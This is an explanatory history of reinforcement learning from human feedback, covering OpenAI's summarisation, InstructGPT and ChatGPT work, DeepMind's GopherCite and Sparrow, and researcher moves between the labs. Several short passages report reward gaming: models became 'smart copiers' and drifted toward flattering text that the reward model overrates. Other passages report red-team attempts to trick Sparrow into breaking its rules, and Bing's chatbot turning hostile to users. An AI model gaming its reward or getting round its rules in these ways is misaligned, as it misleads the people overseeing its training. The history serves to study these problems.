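OpenAI did nearly all the early work of applying learning from human preferences to language models, and it built the first widely used product with the method. DeepMind's own language models trained this way, GopherCite and Sparrow, appeared in 2022. DeepMind followed a procedure that OpenAI had already published, but added quoted evidence to the models' answers and collected separate human judgements for each rule. By then several researchers had moved between the two labs, bringing some of what they had learned with them.

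### OpenAI's first attempts

Christiano turned to language models almost as soon as he had finished the 2017 paper. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who later led development of its first GPT models, helped him build a prototype. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network then common for language, which reads text in order and keeps a limited memory of it. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a working version in the first half of 2018, and later said this schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

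Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate. According to Christiano, Irving was the more convinced of the two that they should do this with language models. Language models were also improving quickly. In 2017 Google researchers outside DeepMind introduced the transformer, a network design that lets a model refer back to any part of a long passage. OpenAI used it for GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. Much of the delay was due to engineering, because Irving's team had to build software for training models of this size while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. Nothing public suggests that DeepMind helped with the engineering.

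Ziegler and colleagues published the team's first results in September 2019. All eight authors worked at OpenAI, and they included the three OpenAI researchers who co-wrote the 2017 paper. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For the simpler tasks, contractors saw four continuations of a passage from a book and picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive. About 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

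Summaries were harder. After 60,000 choices, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from an article and skipped the unimportant opening. Contractors preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but liked them no better than the article's first three sentences. The models had learned to produce what contractors rewarded, which was not quite what OpenAI wanted. The researchers suspected that some contractors checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Contractors agreed with the researchers on the best of four summaries of a Reddit post only 46 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time.

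Other groups were working on this too. In the same year, Florian Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a model. Earlier researchers had used human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue. OpenAI's work stood out for its larger models and wider range of tasks.

### What had to change from 2017

For language models, text replaced video clips. The language model is the agent, and its actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) it produces one at a time. People compare several replies to the same prompt, which avoids the 2017 problem of judging clips that began in different situations. The reward model scores only the finished text, whereas in 2017 it scored every moment of a clip.

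The starting point also changed. The 2017 agents began by acting at random, but a language model that chose tokens at random would produce gibberish, and comparing two samples of gibberish would teach people nothing useful. OpenAI therefore began with a pretrained model, which had already learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Such a model can write grammatically and state many facts, so human feedback only has to guide what it writes. The reward model began as a copy of the same network with a new final layer, because it also had to understand language. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the extra training for InstructGPT used less than 2 percent of the computing and data that pretraining had used.

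A pretrained model has something to lose, however. If training simply maximises the reward model's score, the model can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The penalty that Ziegler and colleagues borrowed from Jaques and colleagues counteracts this:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and r is the reward model's score. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives this reply, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would give it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and R is the reward the model learns from.

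Suppose β is 0.1. The reward model gives a useful reply a score of 3, and training has made that reply 100 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46 and R is 2.54. A second reply, full of odd flattery, scores 5, but training has made it about a trillion times as likely, so its penalty is 2.76 and R is 2.24. The useful reply therefore has the higher R, even though the reward model gave it the lower score. A 30-token reply becomes about a trillion times as likely if each token becomes only about 2.5 times as likely.

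The logarithm in the formula, averaged over the model's own replies, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the model's replies varied, since always giving the same reply would take it far from the original model. It also keeps the replies close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, which addresses the failure that DeepMind's researchers had seen in Hero. In the style tasks, people judged only whether a passage was cheerful or descriptive, and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic.

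Ziegler and colleagues found that a weaker penalty let the model earn more reward but made its writing less natural.

### From summaries to ChatGPT

OpenAI's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), dealt with the disagreement between contractors and researchers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave contractors detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how well they were doing. Contractors now agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time when choosing between two summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team also switched from collecting feedback continuously to sending out comparisons in large batches and retraining the models after each batch, which is much easier to organise.

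The models learned to summarise Reddit posts from about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage, but after the researchers allowed for length, people still preferred the best model's summaries about 65 percent of the time. That model also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

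Every author was again at OpenAI, and Christiano led the team. He later said the result seemed ready for production, and some of his colleagues began to apply it to OpenAI's products. This work turned human feedback on language models from a promising experiment into a method that a company could base plans on.

InstructGPT extended training on human feedback from one task to whatever customers asked for. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, which often continued a prompt instead of following it. Leike, by then at OpenAI, pointed out in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might offer to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The model was predicting what would come next on a web page containing that request.

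Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the remedy in three steps:

1. Contractors write good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank the model's replies to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learns from the rankings.
3. The model practises on about 31,000 further prompts and learns from the reward model's scores, with the drift penalty.

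About 40 contractors did the work. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, and 85 percent of the time they preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of its replies, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Training also made the model worse at some standard language tests. The researchers mostly fixed this by mixing some pretraining text into the last stage of training, which worked better than strengthening the drift penalty.

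Ouyang and colleagues said their method followed OpenAI's two earlier papers. They cited DeepMind's 2018 agenda for the aim of training a model to act as its user intends, and the 2017 paper and its Atari follow-up for the origins of RLHF. DeepMind thus contributed to InstructGPT through the joint 2017 paper, its agenda's statement of the goal, and Leike, who led the project with Ryan Lowe.

OpenAI first offered a version of InstructGPT in January 2021, trained only on demonstrations. In January 2022 the company made InstructGPT the default for its customers and called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. But the models it sold were trained slightly differently from those in the InstructGPT paper. According to Christiano, text-davinci-002 still relied on supervised tuning, meaning imitation of good examples, and RLHF came with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released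 in November 2022. He thought there was a modest difference between the two.

ChatGPT followed within days. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. They then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI repeated the process several times. Because the underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which was considerably better than the original GPT-3, people dispute how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues alone would have produced a very similar effect, and that free access and a chat window mattered more. Others thought RLHF made the chatbot controllable enough to release.

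### A third lab with the same roots

Anthropic developed its own assistant while OpenAI was developing InstructGPT. Much of Anthropic's founding team came from OpenAI, and Amodei and Brown both co-wrote its 2021 and 2022 papers. In the 2021 paper, Amanda Askell and her colleagues proposed using language assistants to test ideas about alignment, and tried some simple methods. They also proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, a description that OpenAI borrowed for InstructGPT and DeepMind for Sparrow.

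In April 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used RLHF to train a general chat assistant. A person wrote to the assistant, saw two replies and chose one. In some conversations people picked the more helpful reply, and in others they deliberately picked the worse one to draw out harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a single reward model on all of this feedback. Anthropic had a chatbot trained with RLHF five months before DeepMind described Sparrow and seven months before ChatGPT, although it did not release one to the public until 2023.

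Anthropic, a separate company, reached a similar result, but its researchers had learned the method at OpenAI, two of them on the joint project. Its work should therefore be interpreted carefully as evidence about DeepMind's role.

### DeepMind's GopherCite

DeepMind published its first large language model, Gopher, in December 2021. In March 2022, about two weeks after the InstructGPT paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a version of Gopher that supports its answers with quotations. The researchers wanted to help people who could not tell whether a model's answer was true. A person can check an answer against a short quotation from a web page without doing their own research.

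The system sends a user's question to Google Search and gives the pages it finds to the language model. The model writes an answer and then a supporting quotation, which the software restricts to text that appears word for word in the source. The system generates many answers, and the reward model picks the best.

For training, contractors saw two answers to a question. They marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation was enough to support it, and said which answer they preferred. DeepMind kept only contractors who agreed with the researchers on at least 85 percent of test preferences. DeepMind trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs. Menick and colleagues said they followed the 2017 paper and OpenAI's two papers on language models. They used a similar drift penalty but trained with A2C, DeepMind's algorithm from the Atari experiments. OpenAI had used its own algorithm,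 PPO (proximal policy optimization).

DeepMind's researchers also avoided paying people to write example answers. They prompted Gopher to produce tens of thousands of answers, had contractors mark the good ones, and trained the model on about 5,000 of those.

| Share of answers that people found plausible and supported | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
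| Imitation, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Imitation, best of 64 answers | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several answers | 75% | 67% |

The reward model clearly helped, but for factual questions it helped most as a filter. The best system on those questions used no reinforcement learning and took the highest-scoring of 64 answers. The tests covered fewer than 130 questions of each kind, so the smaller differences mean little. GopherCite could also use the reward model to decline questions. When it declined the 30 percent on which it was least confident, more than 90 percent of its answers to the remaining factual questions were good.

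A supported answer can still be false. GopherCite was no more truthful than before on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because most misconceptions appear in some written source.

DeepMind shares credit for the idea of citing evidence with OpenAI and Google. In December 2021, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and cites what it finds. Google's LaMDA chatbot also gave web addresses as evidence. Menick and colleagues described WebGPT as partly concurrent with their work on GopherCite. WebGPT could run several searches for one question, which GopherCite could not. GopherCite contributed exact quotation and a measurement of how often a quotation supports the claim next to it.

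### Sparrow and its rules

Sparrow was DeepMind's attempt at a model that could hold a whole conversation. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They built it on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and kept GopherCite's use of searches and quotations. Irving, who had started the OpenAI team behind the 2019 paper, was the Sparrow paper's last listed author. The paper came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

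Sparrow's main addition was a set of 23 rules, such as not making threats, not giving financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. OpenAI and Anthropic asked people which reply was better and trained the reward model on those choices, which left the reasons implicit. DeepMind also asked people about each rule separately. A participant received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, then recorded whether it had. DeepMind trained a separate reward model on these records. Its input includes the text of the rule as well as the conversation, so one network can detect violations of all 23 rules.

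Suppose a participant is assigned the rule about financial advice and asks which shares to buy, and Sparrow names a company. In an ordinary comparison, people might well prefer this reply to a refusal because it answers the question, but it still counts as a violation of the rule. Sparrow then learns from both reward models and becomes less likely to name a company unless the gain in preference outweighs the broken rule. The researchers can also see which rules Sparrow breaks most and collect more data on those.

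According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. The same language model with only a written prompt broke the rules about three times as often. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, people found the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time. People also preferred its replies to the prompted model's, so it had not become safer merely by refusing to help.

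These results apply to harms that someone can see in a single conversation. Some harms appear only across many conversations, such as when a chatbot answers questions about one group of people less well than questions about another. Glaese and colleagues found that their training could make this kind of bias worse. They also said the rules needed much more work before being used in a real product. Google's LaMDA team had earlier collected human labels for individual rules, but had not used them separately to correct the model and did not use reinforcement learning.

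Other companies also began judging replies by explicit rules. In December 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges replies against written principles. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 cited the Sparrow paper and described rule-based reward models, in which a language model checks replies against a written rubric during training. Explicit rules are the addition from DeepMind's language-model work most likely to have reached other companies' chatbots. But both companies replaced the human judge with a model, and Anthropic may have thought of written guidelines without Sparrow, since the idea is fairly obvious.

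| Date | Lab | System | What it learned from human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | OpenAI | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Style and summaries |
| September 2020 | OpenAI | Summarisation models | Summaries |
| December 2021 | OpenAI | WebGPT | Answers with web sources |
| January–March 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT | Following instructions |
| March 2022 | DeepMind | GopherCite | Answers with exact quotations |
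| April 2022 | Anthropic | Chat assistant | Helpful and harmless conversation |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow | Conversation with rules and evidence |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | General conversation |

### Why Google's products came later

DeepMind had a working chatbot, Sparrow, before ChatGPT but chose not to release it. Irving told VentureBeat that Sparrow had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types", and that DeepMind was not close to deciding what product it might suit. The company's plans seemed to change after ChatGPT's success. The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* reported that Hassabis was considering a private test version in 2023. Axios still expected a wider release that March (*AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, 2023), but DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public.

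Google opened Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT, to users in March 2023. Bard initially ran on a version of LaMDA, whose published training method was supervised learning and ranking. Google moved it to a newer model, PaLM 2, in May. In September, Search Engine Land quoted Google as saying it had applied "state-of-the-art reinforcement learning techniques" to that model, based on users' feedback. This sounds like RLHF, but the announcement gave no details, and Google may have used some form of RLHF earlier.

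The evidence is clearer for Gemini, the family of models that Google announced in December 2023. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) says the models were trained further after pretraining, including with RLHF, to improve quality and safety. Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, so the new Google DeepMind was responsible for the models behind the company's main chatbot. DeepMind had helped to create the method in 2017, but the earliest clear evidence that its parent company used it in a major product dates from about a year after ChatGPT's release.

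### Researchers who changed labs

| Researcher | From | To | When | Earlier work on human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | OpenAI | DeepMind | Between the 2019 and 2020 papers | Started the team behind the 2019 paper |
| Amodei and Brown | OpenAI | Anthropic | Around the start of 2021 | The 2017 and 2019 papers |
| Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI | Early 2021 | The 2017 paper, Atari, recursive reward modeling |
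| Menick | DeepMind | OpenAI | By November 2022 | GopherCite |
| McAleese, Trebacz and Glaese | DeepMind | OpenAI | By 2024 | GopherCite and Sparrow |
| Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 | InstructGPT and AI-assisted judging |

Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and recursive reward modeling, as Filan noted when introducing him. At OpenAI he took over the team that Christiano had led, which was already building on the summarisation results. The project already had its method and first product version when he joined, and he helped turn it into InstructGPT. In May 2024 he resigned from OpenAI, saying that it had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic later that month.

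Irving moved the other way, from OpenAI to DeepMind. He had started the team that produced OpenAI's 2019 results, and at DeepMind he co-authored the GopherCite and Sparrow papers, so what he learned at OpenAI probably influenced both systems. Some of his co-authors later left for OpenAI. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI thanked Leike and Jacob Menick, GopherCite's first author. Three of Sparrow's four joint first authors were at OpenAI by 2024, and Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz worked there with Leike on CriticGPT.

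The algorithms were in the published papers, so they could spread without anyone changing jobs. Researchers who move bring knowledge that is harder to write down, such as how to word instructions so that contractors apply the researchers' standards, how strong to make the drift penalty, how to recognize a model that has begun to exploit its reward model, and which experiments have failed. For example, Christiano didn't publicly describe the unsuccessful 2017 prototype until years later, but Irving, who joined the team at about that time, presumably knew of it.

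GopherCite may be an example of Irving bringing knowledge from OpenAI to DeepMind. He had worked on both GopherCite and OpenAI's first summaries, and GopherCite's strict selection of contractors dealt with the same problem that had spoiled those summaries. But Stiennon and colleagues had published their own solution in 2020, so Irving's colleagues at DeepMind could have read about it there. Most supposed transfers of knowledge between the labs are uncertain in this way.

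According to a footnote in the InstructGPT paper, Christiano and Askell contributed while at OpenAI, although both had left by the time the paper appeared. A footnote could not show how much of Leike's contribution rested on his years at DeepMind. If credit goes only to the lab where people did the work, InstructGPT is entirely OpenAI's and Sparrow is entirely DeepMind's. If the lab that trained them gets some too, DeepMind shares the credit for InstructGPT because Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, and OpenAI shares the credit for Sparrow because Irving moved the other way. Counting only one of these moves would exaggerate the share of the lab that researcher left.

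Companies' own descriptions add to the confusion. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it called RLHF a method "we helped pioneer in our earlier alignment research", and the first paper it listed was the 2017 one written jointly with DeepMind. The word "helped" allows for DeepMind's contribution, but the announcement doesn't name the lab.

### Human preferences in training in 2026

RLHF is now one of several ways to train a leading model after pretraining. For tasks with answers that a computer can check, developers increasingly use the check as the reward. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or runs the model's code to see whether it passes tests. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this approach prominent. The approach returns to the kind of reward function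 that works for chess and Go. People don't have to compare answers, so a model can practise on far more problems than they could judge.

In 2023 Leike told Filan about an OpenAI experiment in which people judged every step of a mathematical solution. A reward model trained on these judgements worked much better than one trained only on whether the final answer was right, but Leike said it was very unclear whether feedback on each step would keep up in the long run with reinforcement learning on the final answer. DeepSeek's researchers later reported little success with rewards for single steps. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a model could exploit them during long training, but still used reward models based on preferences in the last stage of training R1, to make it more helpful and less harmful.

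AI feedback has also replaced some of the comparisons that contractors made. In Constitutional AI, a language model picks which of two replies better follows a written principle, and a reward model learns from those choices. The procedure is otherwise much the same as in RLHF. Christiano had foreseen something like this, and thought models might eventually predict people's judgements well enough that nobody would need to collect new ones. People still have to write the principles, and developers still need human judgements to check the model's choices.

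People's preferences remain most useful where there is no answer to check, such as whether advice is tactful, an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. Leading companies seldom publish how much of their training relies on each kind of reward, so the current share of human feedback is unknown. The cost of human feedback gives developers a reason to use less of it, and in 2026 work, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim to get the same improvement from far fewer comparisons.

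## Would OpenAI alone have produced the same results?

OpenAI would probably have produced much the same results without DeepMind's three authors. The 2017 paper would have come out a few months later, and the work on language models would hardly have changed. But "without DeepMind" can also mean removing far more than three authors, which gives different answers:

- Leike, Martic and Legg stay out of the 2017 project, and nothing else about DeepMind changes.
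- DeepMind has no safety team, so Leike and his colleagues work somewhere else.
- DeepMind never exists.

### OpenAI's plans before the collaboration

Christiano's early post on Arbital, which contained the basic design, also explained why researchers can't always collect one set of human judgements and reuse it. A system that acts in a complex environment affects which situations it encounters, so a different system needs different training data. This is close to the main practical lesson of the 2017 experiments, that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent trains. OpenAI would probably have learned this without DeepMind.

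*Concrete Problems* came closer to a plan for experiments. It described agents that only sometimes see their reward, and suggested training a model to predict the rewards they don't see. It proposed trying this on simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, and then on Atari games. The 2017 paper tested its method on the same two kinds of task, but used people's comparisons instead of occasional rewards. In December 2016, OpenAI's post about the boat race also suggested human feedback as a remedy.

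After the 2017 project, Christiano planned to move from games to language models and then build a prototype of iterated amplification by around the end of 2018. The plan did not rely on anything that only DeepMind could supply.

But a plan is much less than a working system. Christiano later recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. The project's main purpose was to show they were wrong, so the value of DeepMind's help depends largely on whether OpenAI could have made the method work alone.

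### If DeepMind's authors had stayed out

The simplest way to estimate how much longer OpenAI would have taken alone is to count people. If all six authors worked equally for five months, the project took 30 person-months. OpenAI's three authors would have needed ten months to do that much work, a delay of five months. If Legg only advised, the project took 25 person-months, and the delay falls to about three months.

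This calculation assumes that people can divide research evenly, which they rarely can. OpenAI could also have assigned someone else to the project, such as Ray. But the delay would have been longer if DeepMind's researchers wrote most of the code. Missing a conference deadline could also have lengthened it. The researchers presented the paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose deadline was in May 2017. If they had missed it, the next suitable deadline was probably in late October, for another conference, ICLR.

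DeepMind may have contributed skill as well as time. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that deep reinforcement learning was notoriously unstable. Researchers could train the same agent ten times, changing only the random numbers it started from, and get very different results. A bad result might therefore be due to a faulty reward model, a failure of the learning algorithm, or bad luck. DeepMind had more experience with such problems than any other lab.

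However, neither of the first two authors had long experience with deep reinforcement learning. Leike had just switched from theory, and Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017. Christiano said on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that he then spent years mostly writing code. OpenAI had Schulman, the first author of TRPO, for expert help with the robots. It also released its own version of A2C, the algorithm behind the Atari agents, in August 2017. OpenAI therefore had working code for both algorithms within two months of the paper, and perhaps earlier.

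The project could also have failed. Leike at first expected even the full team to fall short in the time it had, and a team half the size would presumably have had worse odds. Failure would have mattered more than slow progress, because OpenAI might have dropped the idea for years.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI alone had an 80 percent chance of finishing five months late, and a 20 percent chance of giving up until someone revived the idea two years later. The average delay would be:

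0.8 × 5 months + 0.2 × 24 months = 8.8 months

More than half of this delay comes from the small chance that OpenAI would have given up. But Christiano had been thinking about the idea for two years, and Amodei wanted a convincing demonstration of safety research, so neither was likely to drop it after one disappointing attempt.

DeepMind's name also brought attention. The partnership made headlines in The Register ("OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer", 2017) and Wired ("Two Giants of AI Team Up to Head Off the Robot Apocalypse"). The joint paper did much to interest deep reinforcement learning researchers in human feedback, and some of them may have taken it more seriously because the lab behind AlphaGo had worked on it. A paper from OpenAI alone would probably have had less influence on other labs. The absence of DeepMind's name would have mattered less at OpenAI,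 where Christiano, Amodei and Brown already knew what the method could do.

The work on language models would probably have lost little time, because its timing depended on better models and software, not on the 2017 paper. Even if the joint paper had appeared nine months late, in March 2018, it would still have come out before OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018. The 2019 results might have been delayed by up to three months, mainly because Christiano and Brown would have spent longer on the earlier project.

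DeepMind's 2018 agenda would probably still have appeared, since Leike would have been at DeepMind and interested in the same problem. But the agenda drew on the joint experiments, the Atari follow-up and detailed comments from OpenAI's researchers. Without the collaboration, it could have appeared up to a year later, with less evidence to support it.

### If DeepMind had had no safety team

Without DeepMind, Leike would have had to work somewhere else, and OpenAI was an obvious place. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had gone to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to do theory, and that DeepMind became the better place for him once he preferred experiments. Few other labs were doing experimental work on AI safety in early 2017. If he had joined OpenAI, the 2017 paper might have appeared when it did or slightly earlier, since he and Christiano would have shared an office and a code base.

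If Leike had stayed in academia, OpenAI would have found it hard to replace him. In an interview, he said that DeepMind wanted to hire more people with doctorates in machine learning to work on safety, but that too few were interested. He considered the shortage of people much more serious than the shortage of money. DeepMind's decision to build a safety team may therefore have mattered more than its spending on the 2017 project, because it gave researchers like Leike jobs doing this work.

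Of DeepMind's contributions, the 2018 agenda is the one most likely to have been lost if OpenAI had worked alone. No one else was about to write a long paper that listed the challenges of reward modeling and ways to meet them. The idea of recursion was much less likely to be lost. In the discussion of Vika's announcement, Christiano said that he and Irving expected debate and iterated amplification either both to work or both to fail, so the two methods raised very similar research questions. On AXRP, he added that recursive reward modeling shares a limit with both of them, which is that anything people train an AI system to do with these methods must break down into pieces a person can handle. If he is right, researchers could have studied most of the same questions without DeepMind's version.

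Christiano also thought that researchers would probably arrive at methods like amplification "even if people never read anything I write". He pointed to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and University College London's Expert Iteration, two methods for board games that appeared at around the same time. In both, a program searches ahead to find better moves than its neural network would choose, and the network then learns to choose those moves. This is amplification with search in place of a human and helpers. Neither method came from a safety team, which suggests that people who build learning systems naturally come up with this structure.

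For language models, the main loss would have been Leike's leadership at OpenAI from 2021. He arrived at a bad time for the company's safety research, when Christiano, Amodei and Brown had just left or were leaving. But InstructGPT was already under way and Lowe was co-leading it, so without Leike it might have been delayed by only a few months. OpenAI's work on AI-assisted judging, which was closer to his ideas, would probably have suffered more.

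If DeepMind had had no safety team, Irving might have stayed at OpenAI and led its language work himself. That could have roughly offset OpenAI's loss, although DeepMind would probably not have produced GopherCite or Sparrow.

### If DeepMind had never existed

Without DeepMind, much of deep reinforcement learning would also be missing. Christiano and colleagues opened their paper by saying that reinforcement learning had recently succeeded on large problems, and cited three DeepMind papers as evidence: the 2015 paper on its Atari agent, the 2016 paper that A2C is based on, and the AlphaGo paper. Without these successes, researchers would have had less reason to ask how people could give goals to such agents.

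OpenAI could still have run the robot experiments without DeepMind, because the algorithm and the simulator came from American universities. Berkeley researchers were already combining deep networks with reinforcement learning for robotics. But the Atari games were the real test of deep reward models, and DeepMind had made them a standard benchmark for deep reinforcement learning.

Without DeepMind, OpenAI might not have existed, so it makes little sense to ask what OpenAI would have done alone. Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that both he and Altman worried about Google's lead. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman named only Google, but DeepMind was by then Google's best-known AI project. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing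 him extreme stress and that it would be very bad news if it won. Both men had other reasons for starting OpenAI, and its researchers would have been working somewhere even if it had never started.

Language models depended less on DeepMind. Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, and in 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook trained text generators with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. Without DeepMind's results, some of the people who worked on games might even have turned to language sooner. Leike told 80,000 Hours that a few years earlier, it had seemed that very capable AI would come from training agents on large collections of games, such as OpenAI's Universe. DeepMind's results did much to create that impression.

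Any estimate for this case is therefore little more than a guess. The 2017 paper might have appeared one to four years later, or never in a recognisable form. Human feedback might have reached language models at about the same time as it did, or five years later.

### Would someone else have done DeepMind's part?

Several other groups were doing similar work, which makes DeepMind's contribution more replaceable. However, the groups that published after June 2017 could have borrowed from the joint paper.

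The clearest independent example came a month after the joint paper. In July 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley presented a system that learned how people wanted a car to drive. People compared two simulated drives at a time, and the system chose each pair to rule out as many possible reward functions as it could. The group must have done most of this work before the joint paper appeared. But the system's reward function was a weighted sum of features the researchers had chosen, such as the distance to other cars, so it lacked the deep reward model that made the joint paper new.

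Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER used a deep network. After 15 minutes of feedback from a person, its agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did. It learned directly which actions people approved of, without the long practice against a reward model that harder games require. Zhiyu Lin and colleagues also used human feedback in deep reinforcement learning that year, in 3D environments. Several groups were therefore moving from small problems to deep networks at the same time, though none of the others covered as many tasks as OpenAI and DeepMind.

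Research on language was moving in the same direction. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg University trained a reward model on human ratings of 800 translations and used it to train a translation system. The system improved by more than one point on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Some of these researchers had published work on learning from simulated feedback in 2016, so their interest predated the joint paper. Kreutzer's team found ratings on a five-point scale easier to learn from than comparisons. If RLHF had grown out of translation research, people might now be rating chatbot replies on a scale instead of choosing between two.

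Böhm and colleagues in Darmstadt published their reward model for news summaries about two weeks before OpenAI's first results with language models. Researchers at the same university had worked on the 2016 preference-learning algorithm that most resembled the one OpenAI and DeepMind developed together. At MIT, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots in 2019 to produce replies that led to cheerful messages and longer conversations. They used the same kind of drift penalty OpenAI adopted, but wrote the reward functions themselves instead of training a reward model on people's judgements.

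By the end of 2019, researchers outside both labs had built almost every part of RLHF, mostly on a small scale. They lacked a very large language model and the money to collect tens of thousands of judgements, both of which OpenAI had. DeepMind's contribution to the 2017 paper, mainly labour and skill in reinforcement learning, would have been easier to find elsewhere.

### Was RLHF inevitable?

Christiano thinks so. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that RLHF was very simple compared with many other ideas and a natural thing to try. He had expected it to happen at some point, so he called his own work on it "mostly a case of acceleration". By contrast, he thought his later theoretical research was strange and difficult enough that it might never happen without him.

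In an online debate early that year, Christiano said someone would certainly have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He thought Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and tried RLHF or something equally good, even without the earlier safety work. If RLHF had not caught on, he thought the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

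Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no lab focused on making AI more capable had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. Habryka put that period at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He did not accept Schulman as an independent example either, because Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company as Christiano. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no such connection.

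DeepMind described both GopherCite and Sparrow before ChatGPT came out, but it is not a clear counterexample, because it had helped develop the method in 2017 and Irving had brought his experience from OpenAI. Google's LaMDA team is better evidence for Habryka's view. It had a large language model, plenty of money and human ratings of the model's replies, but its published method used supervised learning and ranking instead of reinforcement learning. The groups in Heidelberg and Darmstadt support Christiano's view, because they show that people outside the main labs were having the idea, even if they couldn't apply it to a model the size of GPT-3.

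The two men also disagreed about how much RLHF improved chatbots. Habryka cited the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became hostile to some users. He assumed, based on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that the next best method was not good enough for a product. Another participant in the debate thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as it did.

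If Habryka is right that chatbots needed RLHF to succeed, other companies would have had a strong reason to develop it as soon as they tried to sell one. His evidence therefore suggests a delay of a few years more than it suggests RLHF would never have appeared. If Christiano is right that imitating good examples works nearly as well, companies would have had less reason to develop RLHF, but its absence would also have mattered less.

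Christiano and Habryka both had some stake in the argument. Critics, including Habryka, were blaming RLHF for speeding up a dangerous technology, and if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano deserved less blame as well as less credit. Habryka recalled that the work's defenders had earlier argued that it might well not happen without them.

Much of this dispute, however, does not affect DeepMind's share of the credit. Christiano and Habryka were arguing about what would have happened without the safety researchers who developed RLHF. If DeepMind's authors had not taken part, OpenAI would still have had Christiano, Amodei and Irving, and even Habryka's view implies that they mattered most. His argument applies more strongly to a scenario without OpenAI's team.

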